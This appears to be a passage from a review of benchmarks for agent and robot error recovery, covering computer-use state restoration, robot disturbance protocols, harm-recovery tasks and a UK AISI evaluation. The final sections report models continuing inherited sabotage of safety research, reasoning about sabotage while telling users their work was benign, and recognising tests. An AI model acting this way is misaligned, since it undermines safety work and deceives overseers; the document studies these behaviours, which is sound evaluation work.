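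Bang and colleagues conclude from the table that extra steps don't help agents recover. But the rates of the first three agents may fall because these agents repair the error and then continue the task. With two steps, an agent might close the terminal and run out of steps near the target. With ten, it might close the terminal, choose the font and save the document. It would have done what the user wanted, but ReTrace would count the attempt as a failure because the screen wouldn't match the target. Counting how often these agents finished the task by their own route would test this explanation.

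A low implicit rate therefore shows that agents rarely return to the exact earlier state when nobody asks them to, but it doesn't show how often they fail to deal with the error. Looser criteria give much higher figures. In *PrecogUI* (2026), which describes an agent that can navigate back or load a checkpoint, about 70% to 73% of the episodes with a recovery attempt resumed successfully.

Explicit instructions raised the restoration rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the two benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-CUA and Qwen3.5-9B gained the most, but even the best agents still often failed. Bang and colleagues conclude that these agents have a latent ability to restore states but rarely use it.

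The paper's introduction describes the improvement as more than tenfold, which can't be true of every agent and setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 27.0% could not rise tenfold without exceeding 100%. A gain of 17.86 points is a tenfold rise only if the starting rate is below 2%, but the five agents in the table average at least 5.2% at every step limit.

Bang and colleagues offer further evidence that agents rarely try to return to an earlier state. They compared the agents' stated reasoning with the recovery instructions and found less similarity under implicit recovery than under explicit recovery. But agents in the explicit condition had the instructions in their context, so the difference may have come from agents repeating the wording.

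They also suggest that training on runs that only move forward weakens the ability to go back, because EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which both had extensive training in computer use, gained less from explicit instructions. The evidence is weak because the two agents performed very differently. Across four combinations of settings, EvoCUA-32B restored 0% to 4.4% of the short OSWorld cases under explicit instructions, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B restored 26.7% to 31.7%. On WindowsAgentArena, EvoCUA-32B restored 14% to 20%. The agents also faced different cases, because each agent's cases came from its own successful runs. Presentations made up 38% of EvoCUA-32B's OSWorld cases and 13% of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's. Comparing one model before and after such training would be a better test.

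### Comparison with human judgments

Twelve people judged whether agents had restored the target. Bang and colleagues showed them only cases in which ReTrace disagreed with another judging method, with 50 cases for each of the other methods.

| Alternative to ReTrace | Cases in which people sided with ReTrace |
| --- | --- |
| Replay without the screenshot check | 82% |
| Screenshot check without replay | 63% |
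| GPT-5.4 as judge | 54% |

The last figure is close to chance for 50 cases, so ReTrace has no clear advantage over asking GPT-5.4. The human labels are also only moderately reliable, with a kappa of 0.45.

The screenshot check is clearly necessary by this standard. A replay can succeed from a state that differs visibly from the target, for example if the next recorded action happens to close an unwanted window. But the study provides less support for the replay, which is meant to detect hidden changes. Under the guidelines, the judges were to treat visual similarity as the main signal. They could also read the record of the agent's actions, but they could not directly see the computer's hidden state.

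### Resuming from an ideal earlier state

Bang and colleagues also estimated how much an agent could gain if recovery always worked. They took 83 OSWorld runs that EvoCUA-32B had failed and used another model, Qwen3.6-Plus, to find the step where each run first went wrong. They then restored an earlier state by resetting the computer and replaying the recorded actions, and let EvoCUA-32B try again from there.

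The experiment compared four starting points: the beginning, the step just before the error, a random earlier step, and a step chosen by Qwen3.6-Plus. The agent made five attempts from each, and the experiment measured whether at least one of the first *K* attempts succeeded, for *K* from 1 to 5. All three later starting points did better than a full restart. Their advantage was largest when the agent had few attempts and shrank as it got more.

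Resuming later in a run preserves correct work and leaves fewer steps in which to make a new mistake. Even resuming from a random earlier step worked better than a full restart, so the agent could benefit without finding the best one. However, the experiment covers only one agent and excludes runs that the software could not replay.

It also doesn't compare rewinding with continuing from the error, which is what an agent normally does. Lim and colleagues made that comparison on Android phones and found that rewinding helped.

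### Letting agents restore states during a task

In ordinary use, an agent has to get back to the earlier state by itself. To test this, Bang and colleagues had Qwen3.6-Plus watch for errors during OSWorld tasks. When Qwen3.6-Plus found an error, it chose a step to return to, and the tested model had ten extra steps to restore that state before continuing. The table gives the share of tasks completed over two runs when the recovery instructions included a summary of the target state.

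| Agent | Without recovery | With recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.27% ± 0.70 | 71.81% ± 1.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.76% ± 0.64 | 41.56% ± 4.14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.25% ± 1.55 | 15.74% ± 0.65 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.88% ± 4.39 | 51.55% ± 2.54 |

The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the claim that recovery helps some agents and harms others remains uncertain. The best evidence for a benefit comes from a separate experiment with three runs of Qwen3.5-9B. The success rate rose from 39.38% to 44.26% when the model saw the history up to the target state. With three other kinds of context, the gains were 0.8 to 1.7 points.

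Even the larger gain may not come entirely from restoring the computer, because the system also uses a second model to detect errors and deletes the steps after the target from the agent's history. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that removing mistakes from the history could help by itself. Testing a version that detected errors and shortened the history but left the computer alone would show how much the restoration contributes.

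Bang and colleagues also examined how agents continue from a badly restored state. In the font task, a terminal still covered the document, but the agent scrolled as if the list of fonts were open. They attribute this to the agent failing to keep track of the computer's state. However, after a recovery attempt, their software sends the agent a message that the environment has been restored, so the agent may have believed this false message. In another task, the cursor happened to be on an alignment button, and the agent clicked it without first selecting the text. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tests models on a related skill, working out what an action changed on a desktop.

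### Tasks that cannot be replayed or undone

ReTrace can use only tasks that the agent has already solved and that replay reliably. About 64% of the possible starting points passed the three replays, but only 227 of 1,277 did for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld. Tasks that depend on exact timing or changing content are probably the most likely to be excluded. The filtering and sampling also changed the mix of tasks, so that spreadsheets and presentations make up 30% of OSWorld but 56% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results therefore provide little evidence about restoring a state in software that changes by itself, or in tasks that the agent doesn't know how to do.

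Actions can also have effects outside the computer. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes between reversible actions, actions the agent can only compensate for, and irreversible actions. Its system shows the user which effects a rollback won't undo. According to Waghmare and Sufi, an agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if a full record of that state exists, the agent can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state.

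Restoring the earlier state may be the wrong thing to do, even when an agent can do it exactly. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests on shared files, restoring a saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased changes that someone else had made since. Merging the versions kept the other person's changes when they were in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look as it had before, which would be a successful recovery by ReTrace's criterion, but it also deleted a row that someone else had added to the table.

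## Moving objects while a robot is working

A robot that drops a bowl has to deal with it where it lands, whereas a computer can sometimes return to an earlier state by loading a snapshot. Researchers test how well robots recover from such problems by moving objects, knocking the arm off course or opening the gripper partway through a task.

Most robots in these tests run a vision-language-action policy (VLA), a model that receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements of the arm and gripper. It usually outputs several movements at once, and the robot executes them before the model receives a new image. In the real-robot experiments in *Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the arm executes eight commands between images, at ten commands per second, so it acts without new images for 0.8 seconds.

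Moving the bowl before the episode starts tests generalization, because the policy only has to cope with an unfamiliar arrangement. Many VLAs already fail at this. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) gives examples from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, in which policies reached for where an object had usually been during training. If the bowl moves during the episode, the policy also has to abandon a movement it has already begun, which tests recovery.

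Moving an object during an episode tests generalization as well as recovery, because the object ends up in an unfamiliar place. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (Grant, Rothenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the VLA π0.5 on objects that jumped at one of three moments, the earliest before the policy had seen the scene. After these early jumps, π0.5 succeeded in 5 of 15 trials at 5 cm and 1 of 15 at 10 cm. It did no worse after the later jumps, succeeding in 12 of 30 and 4 of 30. Most of its failures therefore probably came from the unfamiliar position rather than the interruption.

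Work on recovering from such failures is much older than VLAs. Grant and colleagues cite PLANEX, a program from 1972 that repeated the failed part of a robot's plan before making a new one.

### Four protocols

Four recent protocols differ in what they disturb and what they count as recovery. *HELM* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIBERO-Recovery, and Grant and colleagues introduce LIBERO-Displace. Zhang and colleagues disturb a real robot arm. *CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FSR-Bench, which places simulated two-armed robots in situations where a failure has already happened.

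| Protocol | Disturbance | Moment | Criterion of recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO-Recovery | An object shifts by up to 5 cm along each axis, or the gripper's state flips | A random boundary between subgoals | The robot completes the task |
| LIBERO-Displace | The target object slides or jumps 2, 5 or 10 cm | Before the first movement, halfway to the object, or just before the gripper closes | The robot completes the task |
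| Real arm | A collision, a rearrangement of all objects, or a new instruction | Early, middle or late in a skill | The robot completes the current instruction |
| FSR-Bench | One of 36 kinds of failure | The start of the episode | The robot reaches a specified repaired state within a step limit |

The tasks in LIBERO-Recovery have five or six subgoals, such as picking up a mug and placing it in a cabinet. If the gripper flips open while the robot is holding the mug, the mug falls. If it flips closed after the robot has put the mug down, the policy may only have to open it again. Zeng and colleagues report a single rate for all disturbances, so it isn't clear which ones the robots recovered from.

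In LIBERO-Displace, a jump takes one simulation step, while a slide takes 40, so the object may still be moving when the robot reaches for it. A fixed seed determines the direction, so all systems in a comparison face the same disturbances. Grant and colleagues also measure detection time, from the disturbance until the system detects it, and adaptation time, from detection until the system resumes normal work.

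Zhang and colleagues inject each disturbance at 30%, 55% or 75% of the shortest time the policy needed to complete the skill in clean runs. To imitate a collision, their software turns all six joints by random amounts. It records these amounts and replays them in a paired run without the recovery method. They run each pair back to back so that changes in lighting or camera calibration don't affect the comparison. To rearrange the objects, the controller stops the arm while an operator moves all three by hand. The layouts in the two paired runs therefore match only roughly, and no object moves while the arm is moving.

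FSR-Bench bases its failures on failed runs by policies without any recovery method. Xiao and colleagues measure how far the gripper was from the object when it closed, or how far the object was from its target when the gripper opened, and estimate a distribution of these errors for each stage of the task. They then draw a new error from one of these distributions, apply it to a normal run and let the simulated physics play out, so that an object might slip or tip over. The test starts from the resulting state. Of the 36 kinds of failure, 21 usually need a single correction. The other 15 need several steps or both arms, for example when a second object occupies the target area.

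Because these episodes begin after the failure, FSR-Bench doesn't test whether a robot can interrupt what it is doing. A policy that uses only the current image can't tell whether it tipped the pot over itself or started next to a tipped pot. A system that remembers its earlier actions could use that memory in an ordinary run, but here it has no actions from before the failure to remember.

### Recovery rates with and without each method

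The table gives the main results for each protocol. The rows are not comparable with one another because the tasks, disturbances and criteria differ.

| Protocol | Policy or plan | Without the recovery method | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO-Recovery | OpenVLA | 12.3% | 54.2% |
| LIBERO-Recovery | Octo | 9.8% | 46.3% |
| LIBERO-Displace, 10 cm slide | Scripted plans | 3 of 150 | 90 of 150 |
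| LIBERO-Displace, 10 cm slide | Plans by a language model | 71 of 150 | 107 of 150 |
| Real arm, collision | π0.5 | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Real arm, rearrangement | π0.5 | 4 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| FSR-Bench, easier failures | π0 | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| FSR-Bench, harder failures | π0 | 15.8% | 21.2% |

Zeng and colleagues add a system to OpenVLA that stores images from earlier in the task, predicts whether the next action will fail, and if so, has the policy return to an earlier state. The system also raises success on undisturbed tasks from 58.4% to 81.5%, so part of the gain is not specific to recovery. Still, OpenVLA alone kept only about a fifth of its ordinary success rate after a disturbance, while the full system kept two thirds. Giving OpenVLA a history four times as long raised its recovery rate by only 2.4 points. The separate rates for the ten undisturbed tasks average 56.8% and 79.6%,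 slightly below the reported totals, so the results warrant some caution.

Grant and colleagues' system doesn't use a VLA. Its plans name the objects, and the software looks up their positions when it needs them, so if an object moves, the system can find it again and keep the rest of the plan. The scripted plans are an easy baseline to beat because they contain no checks. The plans written by a language model have a higher starting point because they can check whether a grasp worked and retry it, even with the recovery method switched off. In another comparison using language-model plans, the system succeeded in 91 of 150 trials at 10 cm, compared with 72 for asking for a new plan after every failure.

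People also moved objects by hand while a real arm was working. The arm succeeded in 38 of 40 trials, close to its 77 of 80 without disturbances, and needed no new plan in 36 of the 40. None of these trials had recovery switched off.

Zhang and colleagues tested a method that monitors the policy for unusual internal activity. It then uses synthesised images to predict how the policy would have continued from an earlier, undisturbed state, and moves the arm to a point on that predicted path. It also puts displaced objects back if their new positions would change the path. Across all five conditions, including three with a changed instruction, the number of successful episodes rose from 21 to 90 out of 100, and the number ending in a collision or emergency stop fell from 21 to 5.

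After a rearrangement, this method mainly restores familiar conditions instead of adapting to new ones. In 11 of 13 episodes with a recovery, it moved only the object named in the instruction back to its earlier position. A motion planner has to grasp the object first, which is already much of the work if the instruction was to pick it up. Moving one object takes the arm about 20 seconds. If a person moved the object on purpose, the robot undoes that change, just as restoring an older version of a file can erase someone else's edits.

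On FSR-Bench, Xiao and colleagues trained both versions of each policy on the same examples of corrections. The version with the recovery method adds a monitor that checks the positions of the gripper, object and target in three dimensions. When the monitor finds a problem, it instructs the policy to adjust its position or repeat the step. The gain therefore comes from the monitor and its instructions rather than from extra training. Much of π0's gain comes from one task, lifting a pot, where it rose from 30% to 78% on the easier failures. Without that task, its average gain falls from 18.4 to 11.0 points. Two other policies gained between 3.4 and 8.2 points.

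The studies disagree about whether a robot should return to an earlier state, and neither study's comparison settles the question. Zeng and colleagues found that returning worked better than continuing from the disturbed state (54.2% against 38.7%), but they consider continuing more practical on real robots, where many actions can't be reversed. Xiao and colleagues found that going back to the previous stage raised π0's success on three ordinary simulated tasks only from 39.7% to 45.7%, while their own method reached 64.0%. However, their method was also trained on examples of corrections, and the version that went back was not.

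### Recovery without detection

A policy can recover without detecting that an object has moved. If a cup moves and the policy's next image shows it in its new place, the policy may reach for it there, and a score based on completed tasks counts this as recovery.

Grant and colleagues compared two VLAs with their own system on tasks where objects jumped to a new position. Neither VLA has a way to report a failure. Each entry is the number of successes in 45 trials.

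| System | No move | 2 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 42 | 38 | 17 | 5 |
| OpenVLA | 39 | 25 | 4 | 0 |
| Scripted plans with recovery | 36 | 19 | 23 | 12 |
| Scripted plans without recovery | 27 | 21 | 1 | 0 |

When the object jumped 2 cm, π0.5 did better than the system that checks for changes. A jump this small usually leaves the object within the gripper's grasp, so looking for it again does more harm than good. Some of these successes may not be reactions to the change, since the robot could have caught the object without adjusting its movement. When the object jumped 10 cm, the system with recovery did better than either VLA.

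The VLAs in simulated tests by Zhang and colleagues also recovered without a detector. Without the recovery method, π0.5 completed 65.0% of tasks after the gripper opened and dropped the object, 43.8% after the object moved 12 cm and 28.0% after it tipped over. A dropped object may still lie close to where the policy expects it, whereas a tipped one requires a different grasp.

Even a system built to detect changes can succeed without reporting one. In LIBERO-Displace, the system with recovery succeeded in 102 of 135 trials in which the object slid, and in 44 of those it never reported a detection. Its camera check had registered the object leaving its position, and the software had corrected the movement within the same time step. The other response times depended on how the system found the problem.

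| Disturbance | Detection by camera | Detection by the gripper | Adaptation by changing the target | Adaptation by retreating and looking again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jump | 0.34 s | 2.39 s | 0.00 s | 2.29–2.40 s |
| Slide | 0.53 s | 4.62 s | 0.00 s | 3.52–3.85 s |

Slides take longer to detect because the gripper can hide an object that is still moving as the fingers close. The system then notices only when it finds the gripper empty. At every distance, the system succeeded more often after slides than after jumps (30 of 45 trials against 12 at 10 cm), although Grant and colleagues describe slides as the harder case. In these 45-trial comparisons, the simulator's own success check could also trigger a recovery. A real robot would not have that check, and the 150-trial results in the earlier table don't use it.

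### Making sure that recovery is possible

An agent working on a computer can usually still open a file after a mistake, but an object that a robot drops may roll out of reach. If no action could complete the task, a failure gives no information about the policy. A fair protocol therefore has to include a check that recovery is physically possible.

In simulation, Zhang and colleagues try up to 64 directions for each 12 cm move. They reject any position where the object would touch something other than the table or be beyond a reach of 75 cm. After tipping an object over, they wait for it to settle, then replace the episode if the object has moved too far. On the real arm, they accept a simulated collision only if it leaves the tool at least 10 cm above the table, inside the workspace and clear of the joint limits.

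An object within reach can still be impossible to pick up. In one test, a motion planner attempted 900 grasps, 50 for each combination of object and orientation. It picked up a porcelain mug in 98% of attempts when the mug was upright and 64% when it was on its side. With a change in orientation, the success rate fell from 58% to 36% for a moka pot and from 100% to 0% for a book, because the turned book was wider than the gripper could open.

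In their simulated runs, the software writes displaced objects directly back into position instead of having the arm carry them, so it can restore a book that the arm could never lift. To correct for this, they multiply each success by the probability that the arm could have grasped every object the software restored. If the software restored two mugs lying on their sides, each with a 0.64 chance of being grasped, a successful run would count as 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41 of a success. The correction lowers the average for π0.5 with recovery from 88.2% to 81.9%, still far above the 43.5% without recovery. It doesn't account for whether the arm could then put the objects down correctly.

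Zeng and colleagues describe no such check. Their 5 cm shift can also go up or down, so an object could start in the air or partly inside the table. Some of the failures in LIBERO-Recovery may therefore have been unavoidable. This affects the absolute rates more than the comparison between runs with and without the recovery method, since both include the same kinds of disturbance.

The training corrections in FSR-Bench show that each kind of failure can be repaired, but not that the robot can recover from every starting state. Some of the harder cases deliberately put the target outside the robot's immediate workspace, so the robot has to do something else before it can reach the target.

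For *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, people reviewed the disturbed tasks by watching two runs of each of 1,648 task variants in each of six rounds, more than 82 hours of video in total. They corrected variants with errors and removed those that still failed the review. With any such filter, the recovery rate measures success among disturbances that a robot can overcome, not how often a robot in a real kitchen would recover.

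### Runtime changes across 17 policies

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests policies without adding a recovery method. It has 22 changes that researchers set before the episode and 20 that happen during it. The changes during the episode can move an object or its destination, block the arm's path, hide part of the scene, interrupt or delay the camera images, alter the robot's state, or reword the instruction without changing its meaning. Others drop a command between the policy and the arm, or make the arm execute a sequence of actions chosen for an earlier moment.

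The table shows success rates for six of the 17 policies on eight held-out tasks. The column for objects and scene covers changes such as moving an object or its destination.

| Policy | No change | All runtime changes | Objects and scene | Execution of commands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 81.8% | 77.3% | 96.8% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 76.9% | 58.6% | 90.4% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 73.8% | 60.5% | 88.9% |
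| FastWAM | 97.8% | 70.1% | 43.6% | 89.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 64.6% | 42.8% | 85.3% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 35.3% | 24.9% | 30.8% |

The 17 policies had an average success rate of 89.5% without any change, and runtime changes lowered it by 26.5 points. The rate was 79.0% when commands were executed incorrectly but only 43.0% when objects or the scene changed. A policy that keeps processing new images can often correct for a brief execution fault because the objects have not moved.

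A good score on ordinary tasks didn't guarantee a small drop when objects moved. FastWAM started 4.5 points ahead of π0.5 and ended 3.7 points behind it. But these drops include failures to generalize as well as failures to recover, for the reason given at the start of this section.

Comparing matched changes made before and during the episode helps separate the difficulty of the change itself from the difficulty of being interrupted. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the destination changed before the episode and 29.2% when it changed during the episode, so the interruption seems to have added to the difficulty. Camera changes had the opposite effect, with 6.3% success when they were made before the episode and 60.8% when they were made during it. When the camera changes partway through, the policy has already done part of the task with its normal view, so a runtime change isn't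 always the harder test.

### Failures that robots cause themselves

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) counted how often OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered from its own failures on 12 sets of robot tasks, with no faults injected. GPT-6 Astra is a general model, and it controlled the robots directly by writing numerical movement commands. With each action, it also had to state what it was trying to achieve, such as closing the gripper around an eraser. A critic then compared this intention with images from before and after the action and decided whether the action had failed.

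A failed action counts as recovered if a later action in the same episode verifiably resolves it, for example, when the object rises with the gripper after a second grasp. GPT-6 Astra recovered from 38.9% of its failed actions within ten further actions and from 57.7% by the end of the episode. About half of its successful episodes (49.8%) contained at least one failed action.

The other protocols count whole runs, but this one counts each failed action separately, so one good grasp could resolve several earlier misses and raise the rate. The critic was also GPT-6 Astra, so it may overlook the same things as the model it judges, although Du and colleagues report that its judgments agreed closely with human labels on 400 actions.

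Episodes with no failed actions succeeded 75.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% for episodes with one or two failed actions. Some of this difference is probably because harder tasks produce more failed actions, but there are no matched clean runs from which to estimate how much.

Du and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.81 between the recovery rate and the success rate in episodes with a failure, across the 12 sets of tasks. A strong correlation is expected, since an episode usually can't succeed until the robot has resolved its failures. The model recovered less often from poor alignment between parts than from failed grasps. Nobody had checked beforehand that the objects would stay within reach, so some of the failures it never resolved may have been impossible to repair.

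## Taking over after a harmful or unsafe action

A robot that misses a grasp can often just try again, but trying again may not undo a mistake that harms someone. If an agent posts a file of employees' personal data in a public channel and then posts it in the right one, it has completed its task, but the data is still exposed. A recovery test for such mistakes has to score what the agent does about the harm and whether it tells the people affected.

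Two experiments have an agent take over after a harmful or unsafe action. In BackBench, the agent has already caused some harm and has to limit it. In an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, the agent inherits a deliberate attempt to undermine safety research.

### Tasks that begin after the harm

Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, built BackBench on OSWorld's Ubuntu desktop. Its 50 tasks fall into five categories:

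- Availability: people lose access to a system or resource.
- Financial: someone loses money.
- Integrity: data is lost, corrupted or manipulated.
- Deliberate misuse: someone exploits a system to cause harm.
- Security: a system is under threat, or sensitive data is exposed.

Each starting state appears twice, once with a limit of 15 steps and once with a limit of 50, so the 50 tasks cover 25 situations. In one, the agent has shared a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a general Slack channel instead of the private accounting channel. In Li and colleagues' example recovery, the agent deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team can open the file, posts it in the right channel and tells the people concerned what happened.

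BackBench uses a program to set up the harmful state and describes that state to the agent in the prompt, so it doesn't test whether agents notice that they have caused harm. Li and colleagues assume that a separate classifier has already detected the harm.

They define a good recovery as follows. Let τ be the sequence of states and actions that starts from the harmful state, and let *R*(τ) be a score for how well it matches what people want. The best policy π* is the one with the highest expected score among those that end in a safe state:

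π* = arg max E[*R*(τ)], subject to the final state being safe

A state is safe if the harm has been undone or reduced as far as possible. Many recoveries can reach a safe state, and *R* ranks them. Li and colleagues consulted people to learn what *R* should reward.

### What people want from a recovery

Twenty people with programming skills first compared pairs of recovery plans and explained their choices. The researchers derived eight attributes from these explanations. Another 230 people then rated plans on each attribute from 1 to 5 and chose the plan they would want the agent to carry out. This produced 1,130 comparisons, all based on scenarios written by a language model.

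A logistic regression estimates how each rating affects the odds of a plan being chosen when the other seven ratings stay the same. The percentages below are converted from its coefficients.

| Attribute | Change in odds for one extra point | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | +29% | 0.001 |
| Focus on the core problem | +28% | 0.002 |
| Avoiding side harms | +9% | 0.357 |
| Communication with those affected | +9% | 0.230 |
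| Respect for the user's choices | +6% | 0.490 |
| Likelihood of success | −2% | 0.804 |
| Preventing a repeat | −8% | 0.237 |
| Comprehensiveness | −27% | 0.002 |

If two plans are otherwise equally attractive, one extra point for speed raises a plan's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 56%. Li and colleagues conclude that people prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones.

The rating for likelihood of success had no measurable effect, even though people surely prefer plans that work. This is a reason not to read the table too literally. The plans may have differed too little in how likely they were to succeed, or the ratings may be so correlated that the regression can't separate their effects. The same correlation could exaggerate the apparent dislike of comprehensive plans.

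Preferences also varied with the situation. Communication mattered more when the agent managed access rights or worked in mental health support, and less when it managed social media. Speed mattered more in traffic routing.

Two people rated each of 130 pairs of plans, and they often disagreed about which plan was better (kappa = 0.15). If each plan was equally likely to be chosen, they agreed on about 58% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in values, but some of it could come from careless or arbitrary choices. Asking the same people twice would help distinguish these explanations.

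### A good and a poor recovery of lost files

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent permanently deletes a folder of 40 project files. Last night's backup contains 37 of them, but the user created the other three this morning. The user has also edited documents in other folders since the backup.

| Stage | Good recovery | Poor recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Containment | Stops the clean-up at once | Lets the clean-up finish |
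| Repair | Restores only the deleted folder | Restores the user's entire home folder |
| Check | Compares the restored files with the list of deleted ones | Sees that the folder exists again |
| Report | Explains the mistake, names the three lost files and warns that the others are last night's versions | "Your project folder is back." |

Both agents restore all 37 files, so a test that only checks whether the folder exists would pass both. But the second agent has also overwritten this morning's edits in the other folders. The user doesn't know about either loss and may not notice until they need the files.

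The example also shows why people might mark down a comprehensive plan. Restoring everything takes longer than restoring one folder and puts more of the user's work at risk.

Neither agent can recover the three new files. For such cases, Li and colleagues tell their automated judge that an effective recovery includes documenting the damage, explaining it to the user, preventing a repeat and securing the remaining data. One of their examples of a poor outcome is an agent that discovers the loss of critical data but doesn't document it or tell the user.

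### Choosing among ten recovery plans

Li and colleagues used these preferences to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 recover. Before acting, Claude writes ten plans, and a second model selects one for it to follow. The researchers tested two ways to select the plan. In the first, GPT-4.1 compares the plans in pairs, using the eight attributes as a rubric. In the second, a small reward model (Qwen3-0.6B, trained on the 1,130 human comparisons) scores each plan.

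Thirty people then watched pairs of videos of agents attempting the same task and chose the better recovery.

| Comparison | Share preferring the first | Difference in rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model against Sonnet 4.5 alone | 67% | 120 points |
| Rubric against Sonnet 4.5 alone | 61% | 75 points |
| Reward model against rubric | 57% | 45 points |

The ratings work like chess ratings, and the shares come from the same statistical model. Both methods beat the unaided model by a statistically significant margin, especially with the 15-step limit.

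The evidence that the reward model is better than the rubric is weak. The difference is within the margin of error, and an automated judge based on GPT-4.1 preferred the rubric's recoveries about 60% of the time. Training on people's choices may therefore be little better than telling a model what people value.

It is also unclear how much human preferences contribute to either method's advantage. Sonnet 4.5 on its own received no plan, so some of its disadvantage may come from acting without one. Giving it one of the ten plans at random would have separated the benefit of having a plan from the benefit of choosing a good one.

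These results all come from comparisons, and a recovery can win a comparison because the other one was worse. A 67% preference therefore doesn't measure how often the agent removed the harm. The raters also had instructions to prefer the faster agent when both achieved the same result, so the scores partly reflect speed.

### Why recovery includes telling the user

In the Slack example, deleting the message doesn't help if a colleague has already downloaded the spreadsheet. Someone has to find out who saw it and warn the employees whose data it contained. If the agent deletes the message without telling anyone, nobody knows to do this. A silent repair also keeps the user from checking the agent's work or restricting its access to prevent a repeat.

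In Li and colleagues' study, communication had no significant effect on people's choices, but this is weak evidence that people don't care about being told. The 95% interval runs from about −5% to +25% per point, so the true effect could be nearly as large as the estimate for speed. More importantly, everyone in the study had read a description of the harm before choosing a plan, so none of them were in the position of a user who doesn't know that anything went wrong.

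BackBench only partly tests disclosure. According to the instructions for writing plans, the agent has no credentials for emailing the user or anyone else affected, although it can leave a note or use another channel. The human raters were asked to consider communication, but the automated judge scores only the outcome, speed of containment, collateral damage and efficiency. The judge's instructions mention telling the user mainly for harm that can't be undone, so an agent that silently repairs reversible damage could still score well.

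### Inheriting an attempt to undermine safety research

Disclosure is more central to UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), in which the tested model acts as a research assistant at a company that develops advanced AI. A model in this role could weaken safety work in ways that are hard to detect, making later models less safe.

The scenarios vary the purpose of the research, its method, and whether it would affect the tested model, for example by changing or replacing it. According to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), this last variation tests whether a model behaves differently when it faces a "replacement threat".

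One part of the evaluation gives models a clean start. Across the suite's 297 scenarios, none of the four Claude models tested tried to undermine the research. An automated grader flagged some runs, but human reviewers attributed these flags to grader errors.

The other part, the continuation evaluation, injects the misconduct. A separate model writes a realistic history in which an agent has begun to undermine a research task. The researchers cut this history at various points and give it to the tested model as the earlier part of its own run. The tested model continues the run inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Graders record whether it reports and corrects the sabotage or actively continues it.

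Reporting the problem matters here because if the agent corrected it silently, the researchers would still trust whatever had produced the earlier work. They might not check its other results, which could have the same problem.

Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. The remaining cases are not necessarily recoveries, because a model might finish its task without adding to the sabotage or mentioning it.

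UK AISI also compared the models' reasoning with what they told users. In some runs, a model reasoned about sabotage but described its work as benign. When the inherited history already contained reasoning about sabotage and the model actively continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview showed this mismatch in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know what causes the difference.

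The 65% is a share of only a small group of runs. If that rate held for every run that Mythos Preview continued, the mismatch would occur in about 4.5% of its runs, compared with at most about 0.3% for the other two models. That is still a large difference, and the mismatch is the worst outcome for the user, who receives a misleading account as well as damaged work.

### How much an inherited history can show

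UK AISI considers these results less direct evidence of risk than runs with a clean start, because a model may never encounter such a history in practice. None of the four models began to undermine research on its own, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often Mythos Preview would start undermining it unprompted.

A model's tendency to continue misconduct could matter where several models share work and one takes over from another. UK AISI also suggests that a model that continues misconduct may be more likely to start it in situations the tests don't cover, but says this relationship remains unclear.

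A model might also behave well because it recognises the test. When asked, all four models could reliably distinguish the evaluation scenarios from real use. Kirk, Souly and colleagues, who ran the study, report that Opus 4.7 was notably more likely than the others to raise the possibility of a test without being asked. Opus 4.7 is also the model that never continued the sabotage, so its result, the best of the four, is the hardest to interpret. Recognising the test is different from recognising that someone else had written the history, which the models rarely did.

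### Results from July 2026

UK AISI later repeated the evaluation with newer models and more realistic environments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, reproduces the results.

| Model | Actively continued | Reasoning and output differed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 13.6% | 15.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.7% | 5.0% |
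| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1% (2 of 1,482) | 1.6% |

Mythos Preview's rate fell from 7% to 1.7%, while Opus 4.7's rose from zero to 0.8%. UK AISI had changed the environments and tested the versions Anthropic released, whereas the first study used earlier versions, so these changes in rate don't show that either model became better or worse. Rates from this evaluation depend heavily on the set-up, and only models tested in the same round can be compared.

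The last column also can't be compared with the earlier 65%. Opus 5 showed a mismatch more often than it continued the sabotage, so this column must include runs in which the model didn't continue it.

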